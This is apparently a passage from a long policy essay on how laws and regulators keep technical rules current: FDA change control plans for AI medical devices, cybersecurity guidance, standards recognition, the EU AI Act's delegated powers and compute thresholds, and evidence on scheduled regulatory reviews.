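*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) highlights that the EU put a similar idea into a general AI law instead of leaving it to the medical regulator. Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning once on the market, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The definition of the term in Article 3(23) also excludes changes the provider planned in that assessment.

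The exemption is only a few lines long, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail a provider has to give. It is unclear whether "we will retrain the model and keep sensitivity above 90%" would be enough. FDA would also want the test data, the statistics and the release procedure. The Act also has no counterpart to FDA's public summaries of plans, because technical documentation goes to assessors and authorities.

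Most AI medical devices would have an outside assessor, known in EU law as a notified body. For many other high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it could both write and approve the list of permitted changes. This would involve almost no delay or renegotiation, but holding the provider accountable would depend on an authority asking for the file later.

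Device makers in the EU must also follow the Medical Device Regulation, which has no equivalent of the AI Act's "substantial modification". A change that Article 43(4) of the AI Act exempts might therefore still need review under the Medical Device Regulation. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that the cost of new assessments often leads companies to sell static models, and that the reform would add change control plans to the regulation. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices, so there is no record of how assessors treat pre-determined changes.

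In 2023, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, and its American and Canadian counterparts published five guiding principles for predetermined change control plans. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and written with the product's whole life in mind. The principles are not binding, but they may let a company selling in several countries write one plan for all of them. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a commentary on the subject, stresses that regulators need version control and traceability to hold makers accountable. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum is preparing its own guidance, according to *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union*.

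### Reissuing guidance under a stable law

A change control plan covers changes to the product, but threats and good practice change too. For cybersecurity, FDA combines a briefly worded legal duty with guidance that it can replace without going back to Congress.

In October 2014, FDA issued its first guidance on what cybersecurity information device makers should submit. The guidance was voluntary and borrowed the five functions of NIST's new Cybersecurity Framework. FDA's legal authority came mainly from general rules on quality. In December 2022, in the same act that created change control plans, Congress added section 524B, which covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, a company must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and must submit a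 plan to find and deal with vulnerabilities after sale "in a reasonable time". The section also requires a list of the device's software components.

None of this specifies a cipher or a testing tool, so it should last. FDA supplies the detail in guidance, which companies may depart from if they satisfy the law another way. But a company that ignores the guidance can expect questions from the reviewer, and it can't sell the device without clearance. Guidance therefore has more influence here than its "nonbinding" label suggests, yet FDA can change it without a vote in Congress or a formal rule.

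FDA can revise its guidance quickly, but it doesn't always do so. It issued cybersecurity guidance for new devices in 2014 and did not finalise a replacement until September 2023, after drafts in 2018 and 2022. In December 2016 it published separate advice on devices already in use. The WannaCry ransomware attack hit hospitals in May 2017, more than six years before FDA finalised the new guidance.

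FDA added a section on the new law in June 2025 and issued the latest version in February 2026, the month its new quality rule took effect. The gaps between final versions fell from almost nine years to 21 months, then to under eight months. Section 524B probably helped speed up the revisions because it gave FDA a specific legal requirement to explain. But the last two revisions mostly updated the guidance to match new law, so they are weak evidence that FDA would respond as quickly to a new kind of attack.

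### Recognising standards, in whole or in part

Under section 514(c) of the same act, FDA can also recognise all or part of a standard written by another body. A company may then declare that its device conforms to the recognised part instead of submitting all the underlying evidence. The standard remains voluntary, because the company can still prove safety in another way.

Partial recognition lets FDA accept the useful parts of a standard without waiting for a committee to fix the rest. FDA also sets transition dates, so companies know how long it will accept the old edition. ISO published a new edition of ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, in December 2019. FDA recognised it that month and accepted declarations under the 2007 edition until December 2022. Anyone may ask FDA to recognise a standard, and FDA has 60 days to reply with reasons.

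FDA's quality rule, by contrast, writes a standard into regulation. The rule has applied since 2 February 2026 and incorporates ISO 13485:2016, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes. That edition was ten years old when the rule took effect, and companies must follow it until FDA amends the rule, even if ISO publishes a newer one. In return they get certainty, and FDA gave them two years to prepare.

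Regulators can only recognize standards that committees have already written. IEC 62304, which sets out how to develop and maintain medical device software, appeared in 2006 and has been amended only once, in 2015. It requires stricter processes for software whose failure could do more harm. Much of it remains useful, because developers of a neural network still need version control and a way to handle faults. But it has no requirements for choosing training data or for detecting a decline in accuracy after release.

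A committee spent years on a second edition that would have extended the standard to health software in general. National bodies rejected the draft in 2021, and the work had to start again. In the D + T/2 model, this reset D to zero while T kept growing. The wider scope probably gave more people a reason to object, which is a risk whenever a committee uses an overdue update to settle other questions.

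FDA could at least work around the gap. According to *AI in imaging*, it recognised AAMI CR34971:2022, a document from a US standards body that applies ISO 14971 to machine learning. The British standards body later published it as well. A company can now use the old software standard alongside newer advice on the risks of AI, and neither committee has to wait for the other. This resembles NIST's use of profiles, although the company has to fit the documents together itself. (European regulators have had less room for this, because harmonised standards for medical devices have also been late.)

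### When nobody can list the changes

A change control plan can cover only the changes a company foresees. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate changes at the time of application.

Two of FDA's hypothetical cases show how strict the limit is. In the first, a company retrains software that detects when an intensive care patient becomes unstable, and notices that the new model can also predict instability before it begins. This might save lives, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the company needs a new application before it can add that claim. In the second, the plan allows the change, but the company has to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one in its protocol, so it also needs a new application.

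I would be wrong to call this a defect in every case. 

The FDA agreed to skip its review only because it had already examined the method, and it has not examined a new claim or a new method.

Continuous learning makes this approach even harder to apply. FDA is willing to consider plans under which software updates itself, and suggests that companies set boundaries on what the automatic updates may change. It also accepts in principle that versions may differ between hospitals, but each version then needs enough local test data. A hospital with 50 fracture patients in its test set might measure a sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 96%. That sample is too small to show reliably whether the software meets a required minimum within that range.

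Generative AI is even harder to regulate. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative device, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March, the agency had given a patient-facing application from RecovryAI "breakthrough" status, which brings closer contact with reviewers but no permission to sell.

Sensitivity and specificity suit a device that answers a fixed question with a known correct answer. A chatbot that advises patients after surgery can be asked an unlimited range of questions, and two good answers to the same question may be worded very differently. The company may also depend on another firm's general-purpose model, which that firm may replace on its own schedule. A change control plan does not permit unrestricted replacement of the model, so it can't easily cover the most likely change to such a product.

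On 18 August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on these devices. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance and contains 26 questions for the public. The law firm Covington (2026) says FDA might judge risk on two scales. One is how strongly the software directs a user towards an action, or whether it takes the action itself, and the other is how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

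FDA's suggested review is more like examining a trainee doctor than testing a thermometer. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* reports that the maker would assess the device's competence on benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical use. After modifying the device, the maker could rerun the benchmarks, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026). This would keep the main idea of a change control plan, which is to fix the test in advance, without requiring the maker to predict every change.

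It would also depend heavily on the benchmark and on whoever marks the answers. Companies increasingly use one language model to judge another's output. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* warns that FDA's guidance on plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges, and that judges from different model families can make the same errors. If a company used these judges to choose an update and then to approve it, an error they shared would pass both checks. The paper proposes an independent clinical evaluation for those updates. It acknowledges that its proposals still need testing and that much of its evidence comes from preprints.

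FDA has raised the possibility of a master file for devices built on someone else's model. The model's developer could use the file to give FDA information for reviews of several devices. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). A master file could save a lot of repeated paperwork, but it wouldn't specify what a device maker must do when the developer withdraws the model.

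According to RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a professional society for regulatory staff, more than 500 comments arrived and their advice conflicted. FDA took 68 months to go from its 2019 discussion paper on change control to final guidance. At that pace, final guidance on generative devices would come in April 2032. Companies may not have to wait that long, because FDA authorised its first change control plans before the change control guidance was final. But until the guidance on generative devices is final, each applicant will have to negotiate its own terms.

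### Evidence after approval

Approving changes in advance makes sense only if somebody notices when the device performs worse in hospitals than it did in testing. Critics have good reason to doubt that this happens reliably. *AEGIS* points out that FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in accuracy, because such a decline isn't a reportable event. A radiologist may report one dangerous miss, but not an increase from 8% to 9% in the share of fractures a model misses.

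The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study of 950 AI devices that FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recall events, most commonly because of errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalled devices with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with about two for validated ones. The timing of the recalls suggests that many faults come to light soon after sale, when monitoring would be most useful. The study did not separate devices with change control plans from the rest, so its figures don't show whether those plans help or harm.

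There is less agreement on whether FDA needs new powers. The Government Accountability Office recommended in 2024 that FDA identify the legal changes it needs to oversee AI devices and tell Congress about them. Congress has since ordered FDA to assess its powers to monitor devices after deployment, and in September 2025 FDA asked the public how to measure the devices' real-world performance. The Congressional Research Service reports that others think the existing powers are flexible enough.

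Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank, proposes concentrating extra monitoring on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, and leaving the rest to ordinary safety procedures. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but identifying those devices is difficult because a locked model may look predictable until a hospital changes its scanners.

Change control plans permit updates but don't require them, so they don't close this gap by themselves. FDA does not treat it as a deviation if a company never makes a planned change. The maker of the fracture detector could see its original model fall below 90% in real hospitals, not release Update A, and still be following its plan. Section 515C already lets FDA require notification when a device doesn't function as intended under its plan, so FDA could apply the floors for updates to continued use as well. This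 would cover only the small minority of devices with plans, and companies would need hospitals to tell them which fractures the software had missed.

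## Can a law let someone else update its technical details?

Congress allowed FDA to approve future changes to one company's device. A legislature can also let an agency change a number or a list in the law itself, which alters everyone's duties at once. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission several such powers. One lets it change a threshold for the amount of computing used to train a general-purpose model, such as the model behind a chatbot. Above that threshold, the law presumes the model poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would brief EU governments that September on plans to update the threshold. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have done so.

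### Agencies, delegated acts and outside documents

In the United States, Congress usually sets a goal and lets an agency write the binding rules. The agency publishes a proposal, responds to public comments and issues a final rule, which a court can strike down. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has rarely found that a law fails this test, and it kept the test in June 2025 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

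Rulemaking avoids a vote in Congress, but it can still be slow. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, had taken more than seven years on average to issue a safety standard. The times ranged from 15 months to 19 years.

An EU law can leave details to the Commission through two main instruments. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission uses a delegated act to amend or add non-essential elements of a law, and an implementing act so that everyone applies the law in the same way. For example, the Commission would need a delegated act to raise the AI Act's computing threshold and an implementing act to set out the procedure for fining a developer. A committee of officials from the member states normally votes on implementing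 acts. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must keep the essential political choices for themselves. RTR, an Austrian regulator, explains that legislators delegate the rest because they want a law to provide certainty for years, ideally decades, but current developments sometimes make a revision necessary.

Lawmakers can also refer to a document someone else wrote, such as an ISO standard. They then have to decide which edition they mean.

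### A dated edition or the current one

A static reference in a law names one edition of a standard, as FDA's quality rule does with ISO 13485:2016. A dynamic reference points to whichever edition is current, so the legal duty changes when the outside body publishes a new one.

Static references add to the delay. If a committee takes three years to draft a standard and an agency takes OSHA's average of seven years to adopt the new edition, the evidence behind it is already ten years old when the duty begins. OSHA's rule on overhead cranes, which dates from the 1970s, has long referred to a 1967 industry code.

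US federal agencies have to use static references in binding rules, meaning references to one fixed edition of an outside document. An agency generally can't enforce a rule against people unless it has published the text in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. An outside document counts as published there if the journal's director approves the reference. Under 1 CFR part 51, that approval covers only the edition the director has seen. To adopt a later edition, the agency has to amend its own rule, usually after another round of public comment.

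Dynamic references raise a constitutional objection because they can let a private committee make law. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. The Court described giving such power to private parties as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Several state courts have rejected dynamic references on similar grounds, although others have accepted them where the outside body writes its standard mainly for other purposes. Another objection concerns fair notice, because nobody can comment on an edition that does not exist yet.

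These objections are weaker if a public body makes the final decision. In *Consumers' Research*, a private company calculated what telephone firms owed to a subsidy fund, and the Court accepted this because the regulator kept control. An agency could likewise rely on a committee's expertise and approve each edition itself. In 2011, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, suggested that they use faster methods for uncontroversial updates, such as the direct final rule, which takes effect unless somebody files a significant objection.

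The Texas law that refers to the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile avoids much of the difficulty, because NIST is a public agency and companies don't have to follow the profile. But Texas legislators don't control how NIST revises it.

### What the Commission may change in the AI Act

The European Commission's powers to update the AI Act vary a good deal from one part of the Act to another, although the Commission describes the Act as "easy and quick to adapt".

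Article 7 covers Annex III, the list of uses that count as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission may add or modify a use by delegated act if the use falls within one of the annex's eight areas, such as employment, education or law enforcement, and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. To remove a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

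The Commission cannot change the eight areas themselves or Article 5, which bans some practices outright. If chatbots that offer emotional support turned out to harm many users, Parliament and the Council would have to pass an amendment to cover most of them, because most fit none of the uses now listed and probably none of the eight areas either. Delegation therefore works best when a new problem is a version of one the law already covers.

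Article 51 sets the computing threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs during training. Under paragraph 3, which DATUREX reproduces, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art". It may also supplement the threshold with benchmarks and other indicators. Although the wording is mandatory, the Commission judges when a change is necessary, and the paragraph sets no date.

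Article 97 controls how the Commission uses these powers. Its current text is in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

- The main powers last for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on them at least nine months before the period ends.
- They then continue for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end.
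- Either institution may revoke a power at any time, although delegated acts already in force remain valid.
- After the Commission adopts a delegated act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by three more. An objection from one of them is enough to stop the act. If both say early that they will not object, it can take effect sooner.

The Commission usually also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. A new threshold could therefore take effect about four months after the Commission has a draft, or seven if Parliament or the Council asks for more time. That is much faster than a new edition of an ISO standard, and faster than OSHA's quickest rule in the 2012 study.

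*Article 112 Evaluation and review* requires the Commission to check once a year whether Annex III and the list of banned practices need changing. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also consider whether to add new areas to Annex III or widen existing ones. It must report its findings to Parliament and the Council, but they need not act on them.

### Which powers has it used?

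The Commission does not appear to have used its power to amend Annex III or the computing threshold by December 2026. It has made more use of implementing acts. In March 2025 it adopted one setting up a panel of independent scientific experts, and it has since drafted another on how its AI Office conducts enforcement cases. The Future of Life Institute commented on that draft in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Both acts organise enforcement without changing the Act's scope.

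Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, reported that the Commission had missed the August 2025 deadline for its first yearly review. The review came out on 20 May 2026 and proposed no change to Annex III. Most of the governments that replied thought it was too early for a change, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on them.

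The Commission did collect a fair amount of evidence. It received 547 responses to a consultation, and about a fifth of respondents suggested changes to Annex III. It gave reasons for rejecting particular proposals, deciding, for instance, that cameras detecting traffic offences pose less risk than the police uses already listed because the penalties are usually administrative. It also reviewed 3,791 incidents that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, had recorded between January 2024 and May 2025, and judged about 30% relevant enough for closer study. But the newest incident was almost a year old when the report appeared. The Commission also warned that the OECD's database relies mostly on media coverage and that its short summaries often left out the details needed to classify an incident.

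The review did identify one probable gap. The bans in Article 5 did not clearly cover AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. Parliament and the Council closed this gap in the Digital Omnibus. The review can't have prompted this, because they were already discussing a ban in March, two months before the report came out.

The Omnibus shows that legislation can be quicker than delegation. According to Cooley, a law firm, the Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, just over eight months later. The new ban has applied since 2 December. Over a longer period, the Commission had the power to change the computing threshold by itself but did not use it. Legislators moved quickly because the original high-risk deadline was approaching and public concern about the images was strong. No comparable deadline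 applied to the threshold.

The Omnibus also changed the Commission's powers. A new Article 2(13), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Commission limit some high-risk requirements for products where other EU laws already give equal protection. The Commission may not reduce overall protection, and it must adopt these acts by 2 August 2027. Another new power covers a list of categories for the bodies that assess AI systems, which already has an entry for "emerging AI technologies", including agents. But according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale and must issue guidance instead. The Commission can revise guidance more easily than a binding template, but providers are freer to depart from it.

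### What a computing threshold stands in for

Legislators wanted to identify dangerous models but had no agreed test for danger, so they chose a threshold based on the amount of computing used in training. More computing has usually produced more capable models, and some capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, can cause serious harm. Computing is only an indirect measure of risk, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model.

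A common approximation for the number of operations is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the values a model learns) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ operations, or 9 × 10²⁴, which is just below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations and put it above the threshold, although it would be almost equally capable.

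Two auditors with the same training records should agree on such a figure to within a modest margin. The method is therefore checkable in a narrow sense, but it tracks actual risk less closely over time.

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. EU negotiators agreed on the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in December 2023. If the trend continued for the next 36 months, the computing needed would fall by a factor of 2^(36/8), or about 23. A model that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would then take about 4.4 × 10²³ in December 2026. The ends of the interval give factors of about 6 and 150. This projection is rough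 because the study covered models from 2012 to 2023, but even a sixfold fall would greatly change which models the threshold covers.

An early example was DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024. The company reported that the model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations. That is about a third of the EU threshold, yet on many tests the model matched leading American models from the same year.

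The threshold also leaves out the computing a model does at run time, however long it reasons. Many models now work through a problem at length before answering, and they often do better when they have longer to work. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning. It could do this 500 million times before matching the computing in a training run of 10²⁵ operations. A model's performance also depends on how people set it up, as GPT-6.2 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

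Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), accept most of these limits but still defend training compute as an initial filter. They argue that regulators should use it to choose which models to examine more closely, then base later decisions on tests of the models themselves. This is sensible, but it works only if the filter catches the right models. The EU partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example after a warning from the scientific panel.

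### Should the number go up or down?

Most of the pressure in Europe is to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted it higher to reduce the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi's 2025 report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising it and letting developers rebut the presumption of systemic risk, though the Act already lets a developer argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk. By April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

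But algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold. An ability to help with cyberattacks that was dangerous in 2023 now takes less computing to produce, so a fixed threshold misses some models that have it. People who disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold may agree on all the facts and disagree about its purpose. The threshold has to rise as developers train bigger models if it is meant to pick out the few most advanced ones, but it has to fall if it is meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger.

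The AI Act's definitions fit the first purpose better, since they describe the relevant capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. That supports a higher number. But with a higher number, a model regulated in 2025 could lose its extra safeguards in 2027 only because newer models had overtaken it, even if it could do as much harm as before.

Article 51(3) lets the Commission add benchmarks, which might ease this conflict. It could then raise the computing threshold and still catch smaller models that score highly on dangerous tasks. According to LexisNexis, however, the Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026 but set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk. Raising the threshold without adding other criteria would reduce the workload but leave the problem of efficient models unsolved.

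### Who can change it, and who can only advise?

The question matters more now that the Commission can enforce the rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions after consulting other departments and to update them regularly, and these thresholds applied until the Secretary did so. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it, and President Trump revoked the order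 on 20 January 2025. Because the requirement rested on the president's authority, the thresholds were easy to change, but a president could also revoke the whole requirement in a day.

California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have had a state agency redefine the covered models by regulation from 2027, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires transparency from developers of the most capable models and sets a threshold in the statute of 10²⁶ operations used in training, including later fine-tuning. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training starts that the law will apply to them.

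New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Legislators then amended it to resemble California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will report each year and can write rules to carry out the Act. But an agency's rules can't normally override a number in a statute, so the legislature would have to change the threshold.

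The EU also has a lower threshold, which the Commission set in guidelines rather than in the Act. The guidelines, issued in July 2025, use 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites Epoch AI, a research group, which counted at least 201 models at that level and another 126 that might reach it.

| Threshold | Operations | Who can change it | Who can only advise |
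|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The scientific panel and a board of member states |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | 10²³ | The Commission alone | Anyone it consults |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | The Secretary of Commerce | Other departments |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The state legislature | The Department of Technology |
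| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | The state legislature | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

None of the authorities in the table appears to have changed its number. The two state laws are too new to judge, since California's first recommendation isn't due until January. But officials in the EU and under the federal order could have acted and didn't, so a lack of legal authority can't be the whole explanation.

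### Do review duties lead to change?

US administrations have been promising to review old rules for decades. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for programmes that did so. They found orders or campaigns under Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton, but only Bush's had left a public record of results.

McCray and colleagues compiled 32 federal initiatives, mostly on health, safety and the environment. To count as "planned adaptation", an initiative had to include both a prior commitment to reconsider a rule from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that purpose. Five qualified, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal nutrition. Six of the rejected cases were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency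 had kept them. Other agencies changed rules without gathering evidence, or studied the effects of their rules but did not revise them. The US road safety agency, for example, repeatedly studied its own rules, but its staff knew of no study that had led to a change.

The sample was informal, so five in 32 is not a general success rate for review clauses, and the pattern among the five is more useful. Outsiders, usually Congress, imposed planned adaptation on the agencies, and all five programmes separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided on the rule. For instance, the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, while a different agency certifies aircraft. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) records a later conference that applied planned adaptation to self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

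The air pollution programme has the longest record. Since 1980 the Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits for six common pollutants at least every five years. EPA staff summarise the science, an independent committee checks the summary, and officials decide whether to change the limit. Most of the programme's estimated health benefits come from reducing fine particles.

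| Decision | Result for particles | Years since the last decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Limits apply to particles under 10 micrometres instead of all dust and smoke | 16 |
| 1997 | New limits for particles under 2.5 micrometres | 10 |
| 2006 | Daily limit cut from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre | 9 |
| 2012 | Yearly limit cut from 15 to 12 | 6 |
| 2020 | No change | 8 |
| 2024 | Yearly limit cut from 12 to 9 | 4 |

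After 1987, the average gap between decisions was 7.4 years instead of five. The only decision made on time was a reconsideration of the 2020 result that began after a change of president. In November 2025, under the next president, EPA asked a court to strike down its own 2024 limit.

Even so, five of the six decisions changed the rule. The first two also changed what EPA measured, after research linked smaller particles more closely to illness. McCray and colleagues doubt that these changes would have happened as easily or as quickly without scheduled reviews. They also credit Congress with funding ten years of research for the next reviews, because few people study a question that the government treats as settled. Similarly, a planned review of the computing threshold for AI would give researchers a reason to measure how well computing predicts dangerous abilities, if somebody funds the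 work.

Several air quality reviews began only after a lawsuit. For example, EPA set its limit for lead in 1978 and kept it for 30 years. The agency cut the limit by 90% in 2008, after environmental groups won a court order that forced a review. The groups could show that EPA was late because the statute set a deadline.

The same approach has worked in Europe. An EU law on pesticides and disinfectants required the Commission to adopt criteria for chemicals that disrupt hormones by December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court ruled in 2015 that the Commission had broken the law by failing to act. The Commission adopted the criteria in 2017. Article 51(3) of the AI Act would be much harder to enforce this way, because a court would first have to decide that a new threshold had become "necessary".

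A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators, because the rule expires unless they renew it, but they usually do renew it. In a 1990 survey in *Public Administration Review*, Richard Kearney found that 36 US states had adopted sunset laws for their agencies between 1976 and 1981, and that about a third had since repealed or suspended them. Reviewing every agency took a lot of time, and legislators closed few important ones. At the federal level, 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 had expiry dates, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

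They are also risky for safety rules, because political deadlock would end the protection. Article 97's five-year limit applies to the Commission's power to make changes, so a threshold already in force would survive if that power ended. The power continues unless somebody objects. This makes it unlikely to lapse by accident, but it also means nobody has to explain why it has gone unused.

### Control, capture and predictability

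Critics of delegation worry that it moves political choices to unelected officials. In 2022 the European Commission used a delegated act to classify some investments in gas and nuclear power as sustainable. Many members of the European Parliament thought legislators should make this kind of decision. An objection needed 353 votes and received 278, so the act took effect, and in 2025 the General Court rejected Austria's challenge to it. Parliament can veto a delegated act, but this is hard to do because opponents need a majority of all members, not just of those who vote.

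US law gives legislators a weaker veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one chamber of Congress can't cancel an agency's decision on its own. Since 1996 Congress has had a fast procedure for overturning new rules, but the president must sign the resolution or Congress must override a veto. By the end of 2024 Congress had used it to overturn 20 rules, nearly all just after a change of president. Tight limits on the power to update a law probably protect democratic control better than a veto does. Under Article 7, for example, the Commission can't extend the high-risk rules to a new area of life.

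Letting one institution act alone also raises a concern about capture. An industry that wants a higher threshold then has to persuade only that institution, whose officials may depend on companies for technical information. But legislators can be lobbied too. After complaints from industry and some governments, the Omnibus postponed the main high-risk rules by 16 months through ordinary legislation. McCray and colleagues' five cases suggest that a better safeguard is to have an independent body assess the evidence in public before officials decide. The Commission published its reasons in the Article 112 review, but its own AI Office designed the method and carried out the analysis. The scientific panel could take over both tasks.

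Companies also want to know which rules will apply when they commit money to a training run that may last months. If the Commission lowered the threshold during a run, a developer could acquire duties it had not planned for. McCray and colleagues suspect that regulated companies often prefer a flawed rule to one that keeps changing. A notice period would address most of this concern. A new threshold could apply only to models whose training starts at least six months after publication, although existing models would then stay under the old threshold for as long as people use them.

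A formula could make changes regular and predictable. Since 2015, US agencies have had to raise their maximum civil penalties with inflation every year, without public comment, because Congress chose the price index in advance. A legislature could adjust a computing threshold similarly, for example by tying it to a published estimate of algorithmic progress and letting the regulator depart from the result if it gives reasons. The threshold would then move even if officials did nothing. But the estimate is much less certain than a price index. A halving time of 5 months would divide the threshold by about 5.3 in a year, while one of 14 months would divide it by about 1.8, so legislators would in effect be delegating the decision to whoever produces the estimate.

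## Why were the EU's AI standards late, and what filled the gap?

The European Commission can change some of the AI Act's lists and numbers itself, but private standards bodies write most of the technical detail for high-risk systems. Those bodies originally had until April 2025 to finish, more than a year before the main high-risk rules were due to apply. The first standard with legal effect came in October 2026, after Parliament and the Council had postponed the rules.

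### How a European standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical solutions to European standards. The AI Act follows this design. Article 10, for instance, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm people, but it doesn't specify a statistical test or how large a difference between groups is too large. CEN and its counterpart for electrical products, CENELEC, gave questions like these to JTC 21, a joint committee they created in June 2021.

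The European Commission explained the procedure in February 2026, in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard and the committee drafts it. Commission officials attend as observers and can explain the law, but they do not draft or vote. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act and the request. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers. A published standard that the Commission has not cited does not create this presumption.

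The Commission bases this check on criteria it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. NIST's AI overlays would probably not meet these criteria, because they let each organisation decide how often to scan its systems. Compliance with a harmonised standard should therefore be easier to check than compliance with an overlay, but the standard is also likely to go out of date sooner.

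A revised standard needs a fresh citation because the Commission approves a particular text. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, partly because the Commission supervises them. Letting new editions take effect automatically would raise the same objection as dynamic references do in the United States. The Commission therefore keeps amending its lists of cited standards. In January 2026, for example, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/193* updated a 2021 list for medical devices.

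### From the request to the first citation

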